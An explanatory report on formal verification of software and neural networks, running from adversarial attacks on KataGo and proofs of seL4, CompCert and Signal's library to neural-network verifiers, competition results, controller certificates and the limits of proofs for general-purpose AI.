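Tony Wang and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that they had trained a program solely to defeat KataGo, and that it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. This adversary plays Go badly enough that human amateurs can beat it. It wins by leading KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounding the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur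 and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without help from a computer.

Tom Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developers had added hand-made positions of this type to its training, but a newly trained adversary still won 91% of games. Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender produced a network that lost 81% of its games, and a vision transformer, which has a different architecture, lost 78%. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring.

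Those rates apply to networks from 2023 and early 2024. KataGo's training has continued since then, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a current network would lose. A lower rate still wouldn't be a proof, and full-board Go is still far too large for the methods that solved checkers.

KataGo is a narrow program that plays only Go, and the rules of Go define winning exactly. "KataGo never loses a won position" is therefore a definite property, but Wang and colleagues found counterexamples to it. Even if a network had this property, a proof would need either few enough cases to check or some regularity to reason from, and a network with millions of fitted numbers doesn't obviously have such a regularity.

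### A loop invariant by hand

The game with the pile of counters has a very simple regularity, which makes it possible to prove a program correct for piles of any size:

```
def play(pile):                # pile is 4, 8, 12, ...
    while pile > 0:
        k = opponent(pile)     # the opponent takes 1, 2 or 3
        pile = pile - k
        pile = pile - (4 - k)  # the program replies
    return "the program took the last counter"
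```

The property to prove is that the program always makes legal moves and always takes the last counter. Testing can cover only some piles and some opponents. Proofs about loops usually rely on a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is that the pile is a non-negative multiple of 4.

The invariant holds at the start because the program accepts only piles whose size is a multiple of four. Now suppose it holds at the top of some round and the pile isn't empty, so the pile has 4m counters for some whole number m ≥ 1. The opponent takes k counters, where k is one, two or three, which leaves at least 4 − k. The program then takes 4 − k, which is also one, two or three, so its move is legal. Together the two moves remove four counters, which leaves 4(m − 1), so the invariant holds again.

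Since the pile shrinks by four in every round, the loop must end. It ends when the pile is empty after the program's reply, so the program took the last counter. This short proof covers infinitely many piles and every possible sequence of moves by the opponent.

Choosing the invariant is the difficult part. "The pile is never negative" is also true throughout, but it is too weak to prove anything by itself. It allows a pile of one counter at the top of the loop, which never occurs but would make the round end at −3.

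The proof also relies on the condition, stated in the comment, that the opponent takes one, two or three counters. If the opponent takes five from a pile of eight, the program takes −1, putting a counter back. The pile is then four, so the invariant still holds, but the program has broken the rules of the game. The proof is still correct because it only covers opponents who follow the rules.

### An operating-system kernel and a compiler

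The same kind of reasoning works for programs thousands of lines long, but for decades it took an enormous amount of labour. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which parts of memory. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that they had proved its 8,700 lines of C correct, meaning that the code does only what an abstract specification allows. The proof also implies that the kernel never crashes, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

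The proof had about 200,000 lines and took around 20 person-years, including nine for tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken only about two person-years. Much of the proof effort went into invariants, because a kernel has many data structures that must stay consistent with one another. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and the verification found another 144.

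The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. A compiler translates source code into processor instructions, and a bug in it can introduce errors into the translation of a correct program. CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, comes with a proof that any translation it produces behaves in a way the source program allows, provided the source program does nothing that the C language leaves undefined.

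Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* puts the work on seL4 at "twenty years" and on CompCert at "six". Both figures are person-years, not calendar years.

Random testing provides unusually good evidence that the effort on CompCert was worthwhile. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs, which they had found by generating random C programs. Every compiler they tested had some, but the ones they found in CompCert were only in parts that the proof didn't cover at the time. They had spent about six years of processor time looking for others in CompCert.

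### The Signal proof

Signal's encryption protocol lets two people agree on secret keys and then keeps changing the keys as they exchange messages. The Signal app implements the protocol with a library called libsignal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) presents proofs of libsignal's main security properties. AI agents at Google DeepMind wrote the proofs, which apply to machine code, the instructions that the processor executes, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct.

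One of the properties is forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, where the conversation becomes private again after an attacker loses access. The proofs also cover authentication and the secrecy of the initial handshake.

People worked with one agent to write these goals as specifications in Lean. The project also needed a formal description of AArch64, the instruction set of 64-bit Arm processors, to define what each instruction does. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step, confirmed that the proof established the approved specification.

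The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of Lean. According to Tom's Hardware, about 1.2 million lines concern the protocol's mathematics, and 5.3 million connect it to the behaviour of the binary. All of them depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, which Lean can't check against anything because they define what the theorems mean. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that human experts reviewed every specification and the roughly 1% of the codebase that the agents had flagged for a second look. The work took four weeks.

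Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the result as the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. Its scope is narrower than some headlines suggested. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the team verified a small command-line program linked to libsignal, and only for setting up one-to-one sessions and exchanging messages. The proofs don't cover key generation. A phone runs a different binary, in which the library is part of a larger app. That app could secretly copy messages before encrypting them, even if the library satisfied every theorem.

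The proofs also assume that the low-level cryptography works. Libnanews' *Signal* notes that contracts and assumptions stand in for these components. The computational proofs treat an attacker as an algorithm with limited resources, running on an ordinary computer, and assume that it can't break the underlying ciphers. A separate proof covers the secrecy of the handshake against a future quantum computer, but it is symbolic, meaning that it treats encryption as unbreakable without the key.

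To check that the method could tell good code from bad, the team put two long-fixed bugs back into test versions. In each case the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the code violated one of the symbolic theorems, so the verdict was "refuted" rather than "unknown".

### Cheap proofs and the work of specifying

DeepMind didn't disclose what the Signal work cost, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, but other projects give a better idea of the price. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, a 2026 paper, gives the most specific figures. Agents proved about 5,100 theorems about cryptographic code in the programming language Rust, using 125,000 lines of proof, at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of Rust. If a person-year costs $150,000, seL4 cost about $345 per line of C. The comparison is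 rough, because a kernel is harder to verify than a cryptographic routine and seL4's figure includes building tools, but it is hard to explain a gap of about a hundredfold by those differences alone.

The time savings are also large. The DeepMind researchers quoted by ETV Bharat said that expert teams have historically needed years for a task like the Signal proof, which took four weeks. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel coding agents ported CompCert to Lean in six weeks. That was easier than building CompCert the first time, since the agents could start from a finished design and proof. The Signal proof also benefited from earlier work, since the Signal Foundation had already verified parts of its code.

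A proof checker makes it practical to delegate this work to an agent, because the person who commissioned the proof doesn't need to trust the agent or read its failed attempts. The agents' proofs in the Rust project were wordier than human ones, but that doesn't affect their validity.

The checker can't determine whether a theorem is the right one to prove, so people still have to decide that. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs for a library used in Windows. People review the formal versions of the published standards and the main properties, while agents write the proofs and the intermediate steps. Cryptographic routines are easier to specify because an official standard already defines what they should compute. The DeepMind team had to work out more of the specification itself and spent most of its effort doing so. It wrote that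 deciding what to prove becomes the hard question once proofs are easy to produce.

The same thing happened in a smaller project. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the main human bottleneck was the "trusted base", the definitions and theorem statements that someone must compare by hand with their intended meaning. The AI's drafts worked but were hard to read, a serious flaw in text meant for a person to check. The project still exposed an error in 30 pages of mathematics. One protocol's privacy guarantee was slightly weaker than the company had claimed.

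Even a specification that fits on one line can miss its purpose. For a program that compresses files, a natural choice is:

for every file x:  decompress(compress(x)) = x

This requirement is easy to read, and it is exactly what a user needs to avoid losing data. But a "compressor" that returns every file unchanged also meets it. We can't fix this by also requiring every compressed file to be shorter than the original, because no program can meet both requirements. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, counting the empty file, so at least two files would have the same compressed version, and no decompressor could recover both. The engineer therefore has to decide which files should shrink and by how much, because Lean or another prover can't make that decision.

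## Proving a property of a trained neural network

A feed-forward network passes numbers from one layer to the next without loops, so a proof about it doesn't need a loop invariant. The ReLUs make the proof difficult because each one may be on for some inputs and off for others. Verifiers therefore calculate limits on the network's output, starting with rough limits and refining them only where the rough ones don't settle the property.

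### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. It has two ReLUs and one output:

```
a₁ = x₁ + x₂        h₁ = max(0, a₁)
a₂ = x₁ − x₂        h₂ = max(0, a₂)

y  = h₁ + h₂
```

The largest possible output is 2. If both ReLUs are on, y equals a₁ + a₂, which is 2x₁. If only one is on, y equals x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, and if both are off, y is 0. None of these can exceed 2, and the input (1, 0) gives 2.

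A network with 300 ReLUs has too many cases to list like this, so suppose we don't know the maximum of y. A verifier has to decide whether y is at most 3, whether it is at most 2.5, and whether it is at most 1.5. The first two properties are true and the third is false.

### Interval bounds

Interval arithmetic, which the first section applied to the program `total`, takes four steps here:

1. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so a₁ lies between −2 and 2.
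2. Subtracting x₂ instead of adding it gives the same range, so a₂ also lies between −2 and 2.
3. A ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2.
4. The sum y therefore lies between 0 and 4.

This proves that y is at most 4, but it doesn't prove any of the three properties. For y to be 4, the input would have to be (1, 1) and (1, −1) at once. As with `total`, the method doesn't account for a₁ and a₂ depending on the same inputs.

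### Linear relaxation of a ReLU

A linear relaxation keeps that connection by bounding each ReLU with straight lines instead of two fixed numbers. Suppose interval arithmetic has shown that a lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. On that range, the graph of max(0, a) is flat up to zero and then rises. The lowest straight line that stays above it connects its two ends:

h ≤ u(a − l) / (u − l)

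Two more lines, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a, bound the graph from below. The three lines form a triangle that contains every value the ReLU can produce and some it can't. The ReLU needs no relaxation if it is always on (l ≥ 0) or always off (u ≤ 0).

In the small network, l is −2 and u is 2 for both units, so the upper lines are

h₁ ≤ a₁/2 + 1
h₂ ≤ a₂/2 + 1

Adding the two upper bounds gives y ≤ (a₁ + a₂)/2 + 2. Since a₁ + a₂ = 2x₁, y is at most x₁ + 2, which is at most 3, so the relaxation immediately proves the first property.

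A limit of 3 is too high to prove that y is at most 2.5. The verifier can look for an input where the relaxed model reaches 3, and (1, 0) is one. At that input, a₁ and a₂ are both 1, so the upper lines allow h₁ and h₂ to be 1.5 each, which add up to 3. In the real network, h₁ and h₂ are both 1, so y is 2. Since 2 doesn't exceed 2.5, this counterexample is spurious, and the verdict so far is "unknown".

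The same input disproves the third property. The real output at (1, 0) is 2, which is more than 1.5, so the verifier reports "refuted" and gives (1, 0) as the counterexample.

In deeper networks, a method called bound propagation works backwards from the output, layer by layer, replacing each ReLU with a line that bounds it until only a linear formula in the inputs is left. When a unit has a negative weight, an upper limit on the output requires a line below the ReLU instead of above it. The lower bound h ≥ αa holds for any slope α between 0 and 1, but some choices of α give much tighter limits than others. α,β-CROWN, the strongest current verifier, adjusts this slope automatically and takes the α in its name from it.

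### Branch and bound

To prove the second property, the verifier needs a tighter limit. Branch and bound splits the problem into cases, calculates a limit for each one, and splits again wherever the limit is still too high. Splitting on a ReLU treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, and the unit is exactly linear in each.

| Case | Assumption | Upper limit on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | x₁ + 2, at most 3 | split on h₁ |
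| A | a₁ ≤ 0, so h₁ = 0 | a₂/2 + 1, at most 2 | proved |
| B | a₁ ≥ 0, so h₁ = a₁ | a₁ + a₂/2 + 1, at most 3 | split on h₂ |
| B1 | a₁ ≥ 0 and a₂ ≤ 0, so h₂ = 0 | a₁, at most 2 | proved |
| B2 | a₁ ≥ 0 and a₂ ≥ 0, so h₂ = a₂ | a₁ + a₂ = 2x₁, at most 2 | proved |

Case B has another spurious counterexample at (1, 1), where the relaxed y is 3 and the real y is 2. After the second split, every input belongs to case A, B1 or B2, so the property holds everywhere. Two ReLUs have four on-off patterns, but the proof needed only three final cases because A didn't have to be split again.

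A verifier can also split the range of an input. Cutting the square of inputs at x₁ = 0.5 proves the property in one step. On the left, a₁ and a₂ lie between −2 and 1.5, and the relaxation limits y to about 2.14. On the right, they lie between −0.5 and 2, and the limit is 2.4. A cut in the middle, at x₁ = 0, would leave the right half with a limit of about 2.67 and require more cuts. Input splitting works well for networks with few inputs, such as the five-input ACAS Xu networks. For image networks with thousands of inputs, splitting on ReLUs usually scales better.

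If a network contains only ReLUs and linear steps, branch and bound with ReLU splitting is complete, apart from rounding errors, because in the worst case it splits on every ReLU and leaves nothing to relax. The running time depends heavily on which ReLU it splits first. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) gives an example with two ReLUs where assuming that the first is off forces the second off too, so that branch needs no more splits. Starting with the second ReLU leaves the first undecided in both branches. Swisa and Katz trained a program to choose the splits for the ACAS Xu networks, using about 5% of the problems for training. It reduced the average running time by 6% to 56% compared with fixed rules.

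Developers often change a network slightly after verifying it, for example by rounding its weights to save memory. Verifiers normally then start again from scratch, although splits that worked for the original network often work for the changed one. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, stored the tree of cases from the first proof and reused its most effective splits. This made verification 2.4 times as fast on average for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS Xu.

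### From Reluplex to current verifiers

Before 2017, specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. General-purpose solvers treated every ReLU as an either-or choice, so they often had to check an exponential number of cases. Reluplex, the method that Katz and colleagues tested on ACAS Xu, postpones these choices for as long as possible.

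Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Simplex starts with values that violate some of the inequalities and fixes the violations one at a time. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, a for its input and h for its output, and temporarily allows h to differ from max(0, a).

To check whether y is at most 2.5 in the small network, Reluplex would search for values with y above 2.5. It might begin with h₁ and h₂ slightly above 1.25 while a₁ and a₂ are still 0, which violates both ReLUs. Raising a₁ and a₂ to match h₁ and h₂ repairs the ReLUs, but x₁ is half the sum of a₁ and a₂, so it now exceeds 1.25, which is outside its allowed range. Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two cases only if such repairs keep failing. Katz and colleagues found that many ReLUs never needed splitting, which made the search at least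 ten times smaller.

The original running times on ACAS Xu ranged from seconds to days. In 2026 the verifier PyRAT settled most of the same problems in under three seconds each. Part of that speedup comes from hardware, because current tools use graphics processors to calculate the limits for many cases at once. The methods have also changed, and according to Ladner and colleagues, the best-performing tools combine linear bound propagation with branch and bound, as in the worked example.

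### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and a benchmark is a group of related instances. Tools earn no bonus for answering before the time limit.

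The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore counts as much as one with 1,080. Participants vote on the benchmarks. Those with support from at least half of the participants form the regular track, and the rest go into an extended track.

In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. They include malware detectors, controllers for aircraft taxiing, networks that predict flows in a power grid, and many image classifiers. The smallest networks have a few hundred parameters (fitted numbers) and the largest has 138 million. Thirteen tools took part, and these four scored highest:

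| Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted | Total settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the instances. It had also won the year before, when the regular track had 16 benchmarks, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report. Of the 209 instances it left open in 2026, 200 concern image classifiers.

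An AI model wrote most of the runner-up, Vibecheck. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, several other known techniques and a branch-and-bound solver that its developers describe as possibly new. It scored within 3% of the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong verdicts from it. A two-person team can now get close to the best result in one summer, even though research groups have refined their tools for years. However, the benchmarks are public, so anyone building a new tool can test it on problems from earlier years.

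### Why the number of parameters is a poor guide

People often ask how large a network verifiers can handle, and they usually mean the number of parameters. The competition results show why that number alone says little:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller with stability certificate | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
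| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 |

VGGNet16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled all the VGGNet16 instances. One reason is that some of them have a very small input region, in which only a single pixel can change. A small region leaves most ReLUs always on or always off, so there is little to relax or split. In the small network, restricting both inputs to between 0.4 and 0.6 would keep a₁ between 0.8 and 1.2, so the first ReLU would always be on and need no relaxation.

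The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Verifiers can cut a square of inputs into small pieces, as with the cut at x₁ = 0.5. With 3,072 inputs, cutting each input's range in half once would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

The architecture also affects how hard a network is to verify. In a ReLU network, only the ReLUs that can switch need a relaxation. A transformer also multiplies together quantities that depend on the input, and it uses exponentials to turn scores into weights. Each of these steps needs its own approximation, and the errors build up.

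However, the table exaggerates the contrast. The transformer benchmark excludes instances that a simple method could prove and instances with a known counterexample. Its time limit was also 100 seconds per instance, while VGGNet16 instances had about 20 minutes each on average. Another entrant, ACT, reported "proved" for all 200 transformer instances, but a wrong "proved" would be hard to detect because the benchmark has no known counterexamples.

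The drone controller is a clearer case because it has only 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 of its properties and refuted the other 12, but no other tool proved any. The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites networks so that they compute the same function but are harder to verify.

A network with more parameters can be harder to verify than an otherwise similar smaller one. The 60,000 robustness problems mentioned earlier included some for two CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist changes of 2/255. α,β-CROWN timed out on 6.6% of the problems for the narrower classifier and 14.3% for the wider one. For a similar pair trained to resist changes of 8/255, the timeout rate was 1.3% for both, so width doesn't have a consistent effect.

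### Networks that steer a physical system

All the properties so far concern a single output. A controller produces many outputs per second, and each one affects its next input. For example, a cruise-control network reads the distance to the car ahead and sets an acceleration, which changes the distance it reads next. The property to prove is usually that the system never enters a dangerous state or that it reaches a goal in time, so the proof also needs a model of the physics.

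One approach is to calculate reachable sets. The verifier starts with all the initial states, calculates bounds on the controller's outputs for them, and uses the physical model to calculate a set containing every state the system could reach by the next control step. It then repeats the calculation from that set. If none of the sets, including those covering the periods between control steps, contains a dangerous state, the system is safe for the time covered.

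Suppose that x is a vehicle's distance from its target position, negative on one side and positive on the other. At each step, a controller with two ReLUs moves the vehicle:

next(x) = x − ½ · max(0, x) + ½ · max(0, −x)

This halves the vehicle's distance to the target from either side. If x starts between −1 and 1, the true range after one step is −0.5 to 0.5. Interval arithmetic treats the three terms as independent and gives −1.5 to 1.5. Each further step makes the computed range 1.5 times as wide. After ten steps, the computed range allows distances up to about 58, while the real vehicle is within 0.001 of the target.

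A linear relaxation avoids the problem here. It uses max(0, x) ≥ x and max(0, −x) ≤ (1 − x)/2, which together give

next(x) ≤ x − x/2 + (1 − x)/4 = (x + 1)/4 ≤ ½

The lower limit follows in the same way, so the enclosure is exact. In systems with a dozen variables and curved motion, some error remains at every step, and it can grow until the enclosure is too wide to prove the property. The verifier then returns "unknown", even if the controller works well.

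### Lyapunov and barrier certificates

Reachable sets cover a limited time. To prove that a property holds at all future times, engineers look for a certificate, a function of the state that guarantees the desired behaviour if it meets certain conditions. Each condition concerns only one time step, so a verifier can check it like any other property of a network.

A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at a target state. It works like a measure of energy that keeps falling. For a target at 0 and a system that moves in steps, the conditions are:

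1. V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other state x in the region.
2. V(next(x)) < V(x) for every state x in the region except 0.

If time is continuous, the second condition requires V's rate of change to be negative as the system moves. The conditions apply only inside the chosen region, so the system must also stay there. Engineers ensure this by picking a limit c such that all states with V(x) ≤ c form a closed, bounded set inside the region. Since V keeps falling, a system that starts in this set can't leave it. If V and the motion are continuous, the system also approaches the target.

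For the vehicle, V(x) = |x| satisfies both conditions because each step halves |x|. For a realistic system, developers often train a second network to serve as V. They then combine the controller, the physical model and V into one network, and the verifier searches for a state from which V does not decrease.

The drone benchmark with 275 parameters is a problem of this kind. Each specification covers a ring of states where V is between two limits. The ring can leave out the area right around the target, where V is almost zero and its decrease is too small to check reliably. The physical model is a small network trained to approximate the drone's motion, so the proofs apply to that approximation. The α,β-CROWN developers had worked on such problems before, and in 2025 they reported that a new way of discarding parts of the input region more than halved the running time for Lyapunov functions.

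A barrier certificate B proves that a system never reaches a dangerous state. Its conditions are:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state.
2. B(x) > 0 for every dangerous state.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(next(x)) ≤ 0.

The system starts in the set where B is at most 0, and by the third condition it can never leave that set, so it never reaches a dangerous state. The reasoning is the same as for the loop invariant in the counter game. Suppose the vehicle starts within 0.8 of its target and any distance beyond 2 is dangerous. Then B(x) = |x| − 1 meets all three conditions.

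In one competition benchmark, cersyve, trained networks serve as safety certificates for systems with two to six state variables. Each network must meet its conditions over the entire bounded state space, not just near a few samples. Three tools settled all 12 instances, proving six and refuting six. A refutation shows only that the network fails one of the conditions, not that the system is dangerous. Another certificate might still prove the same system safe.

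### ARCH-COMP 2026

A separate annual competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for controllers of physical systems. In 2026 four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, call the event a friendly competition and don't rank the tools. Here are some results for three of them:

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
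| Cruise control when the car ahead brakes | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Drone that must reach and hold an altitude | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unknown |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Airplane that must stay within limits on tilt and drift | refuted, 6.8 s | refuted, 6.1 s | refuted, 1.9 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | unknown |
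| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | not reported | unknown |

The controllers are small, with at most five hidden layers and about a thousand units. In competitions, verifiers check some far larger networks in isolation. In a control problem, the tool has to analyse the same network again at every step, and the errors from each analysis carry over to the next. In a benchmark where a cart must balance a pole, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 steps. CORA was the only tool to prove this property, and only after shrinking the range of each initial value to 40% of its original size.

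In the robot results, training greatly affected how quickly a controller could be verified. Both controllers do the same job and have two hidden layers of 64 units each. The developers trained the robust controller on whole sets of possible states instead of single states, and CORA verified it about 180 times as fast as the standard one. CROWN-Reach had to divide the initial states into 640 pieces for the standard controller but only 25 for the robust one. Retraining a network can therefore often be a cheaper way to get a proof than buying more computing time.

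The verdict can also depend on assumptions about things outside the network. One benchmark tests a system, related to ACAS Xu, that tells pilots to climb or descend. The pilot may follow each advisory with any of several accelerations, but some tools can't consider every choice, so the rules let them assume one fixed strategy. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the system safe if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but disproved its safety if the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest to the other aircraft.

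Timing assumptions also affect the result. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that a controller that updates every 0.05 seconds brings a pendulum into the required range in time. The fourth tool, immrax, modeled the controller as reacting continuously and found a run in which the pendulum arrives too late.

Sasaki and colleagues report that the set of proved, refuted and unknown results is essentially unchanged from 2025, although JuliaReach has become several times faster on some problems. The spacecraft docking problem is therefore still unresolved. Its controller is fairly simple, but the speed limit in its specification depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, which makes the property nonlinear. Simulated flights appear to obey the limit, but CORA's enclosure of the possible flights grows too large to prove that they all do. JuliaReach did prove the property after halving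 the range of initial velocities.

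## How far proofs reach into general-purpose AI

A few equations can describe how a cruise controller affects its surroundings, but no such equations exist for an agent that answers medical questions, searches the web and books appointments. Existing proofs about general-purpose AI cover very small models, narrow questions about them, or the ordinary software around them.

### Four differences from a narrow program

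Property 1 of the ACAS Xu networks limits a single score, whereas the natural requirement for a medical chatbot is that it never gives harmful advice. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) explains why this is hard to formalise. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the world, so the specification needs a detailed model of it. Ibuprofen is fine for most people but dangerous for someone with a stomach ulcer, and the chatbot may not know that the user has one. The engineer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but that takes a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

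Proving a requirement about a program's consequences takes a model of the program's surroundings. A proof that a chatbot's readers come to no harm, for example, would need a model of those readers. Property 1 can be proved without modeling the airspace because it relates only a network's inputs to its outputs.

The input space is also much larger. Five 32-bit numbers allow about 10⁴⁸ inputs to an ACAS Xu network, while a prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ forms. Verifiers routinely cover more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ slight variations of one photograph, so size alone isn't decisive. They can do this because the variations form a box, in which each colour value moves by a step or two, and a verifier can bound a whole box at once. Sentences with the same meaning don't form a box. They may share no words, and changing one word can change the meaning,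 as in "take two tablets" and "take ten tablets".

An ACAS Xu network stays fixed, but developers keep replacing the model behind a chatbot, and a proof about one set of weights doesn't carry over to the next. The network also only returns numbers, whereas an agent with tools changes its own future inputs by writing files that it later reads, and it reads web pages that strangers control. Its requests can do damage even when they look harmless, if they trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. To rule that out, a proof would have to cover the database's code as well.

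### Boxes around sentences

The safeNLP benchmark avoids working with text directly by turning sentences into numbers. According to Ladner and colleagues, its developers built the specifications from two collections of sentences, one about whether a chatbot discloses that it isn't human and one about medical safety. They altered characters and words in each relevant sentence and had a language model rephrase it. Another model, Sentence-BERT, converted every version into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the sentence. The specification requires the classifier to give the same label to every point in the smallest box that contains all these embeddings.

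Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and three versions of "Are you a robot?" landed at (0.2, 0.7), (0.4, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.6). The box around them runs from 0.2 to 0.4 in the first number and from 0.6 to 0.9 in the second. A proof covers every point inside the box, but not a fourth version that lands outside it, at (0.5, 0.8). "I like robots" might also land inside the box, in which case the proof would guarantee that the classifier wrongly labels it as the question.

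The real embeddings have 30 numbers, so each box has 2³⁰ corners, more than a billion, but only a handful of sentences determine where its sides are. Most of the box corresponds to no sentence anyone would write. *NLP Verification* (2024), which studies this method, acknowledges that such boxes are imprecise and tries shrinking them or splitting them into clusters. The drawback is that some of the smaller regions contain almost no sentences.

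A "proved" verdict means that the small classifier gives the same label to every point in a region of numbers. That is useful for a filter, but it doesn't show that every message meaning "Are you a robot?" gets that label. A "refuted" verdict comes with a point that the classifier mislabels, but there may be no message that produces this point. The verifier also never examines Sentence-BERT, which converts each message into a point.

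### What researchers have proved about transformers

Current language models are transformers, and so are two image classifiers in the 2026 competition. To make these classifiers verifiable, the benchmark's developers cut them to two and three layers, with three attention heads each, which calculate how strongly different parts of the input affect one another. They also replaced layer normalisation, which rescales numbers by an amount that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which becomes a fixed linear step after training. The models classify only 60% and 62% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The specifications let each colour value change by only a single step, yet the winning verifier left 77 of the 200 problems unsolved.

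Those problems concern local robustness. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved a broader property of even simpler transformers, a lower limit on their accuracy over all inputs. The networks had learned to pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million inputs, so a computer can test them all. This becomes impractical as the lists get longer, so the team looked for proofs that used the networks' internal workings.

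The network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can calculate the attention for each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers, instead of for every list, and then bound how much the rest of the network could disturb the result. The team wrote 102 proof strategies of this general kind and tested them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and a more faithful understanding gave a better guarantee. The main obstacle was small errors in the weights that had no visible pattern. A short proof has to allow for the worst combination of these errors, and the allowances add up from one step to the next.

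Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later applied the approach to networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. For the group they studied most closely, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. In both projects, simple mathematics defines the right answer to every input. A proof about a chatbot's accuracy would also need a definition of the right answer, which better interpretability tools don't provide.

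### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The best-known plans for guaranteed safety don't start by verifying a large language model. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, expect such models to be too messy inside to verify. They would use neural networks to discover how to do a task, then have AI tools rewrite what the networks learned as conventional code that comes with a proof. George Necula developed the idea of such proof-carrying code in the 1990s. Secure hardware would run powerful programs only if they came with such a proof. Similar hardware would control dangerous equipment, so that a DNA synthesiser or a drone would check a proof before acting.

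The plan doesn't require trusting the AI that writes the proofs, because proofs are easy to check even when they are extremely hard to find. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a proof checker for mathematics written in only 300 lines of Python.

They also argue that no other path is safe. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful adversary may find it. This is correct for a fixed program and an exact property, because checking every state would itself be a proof. But that proof may be far too long for anyone to write down, so a system can be safe even though nobody will ever have the proof.

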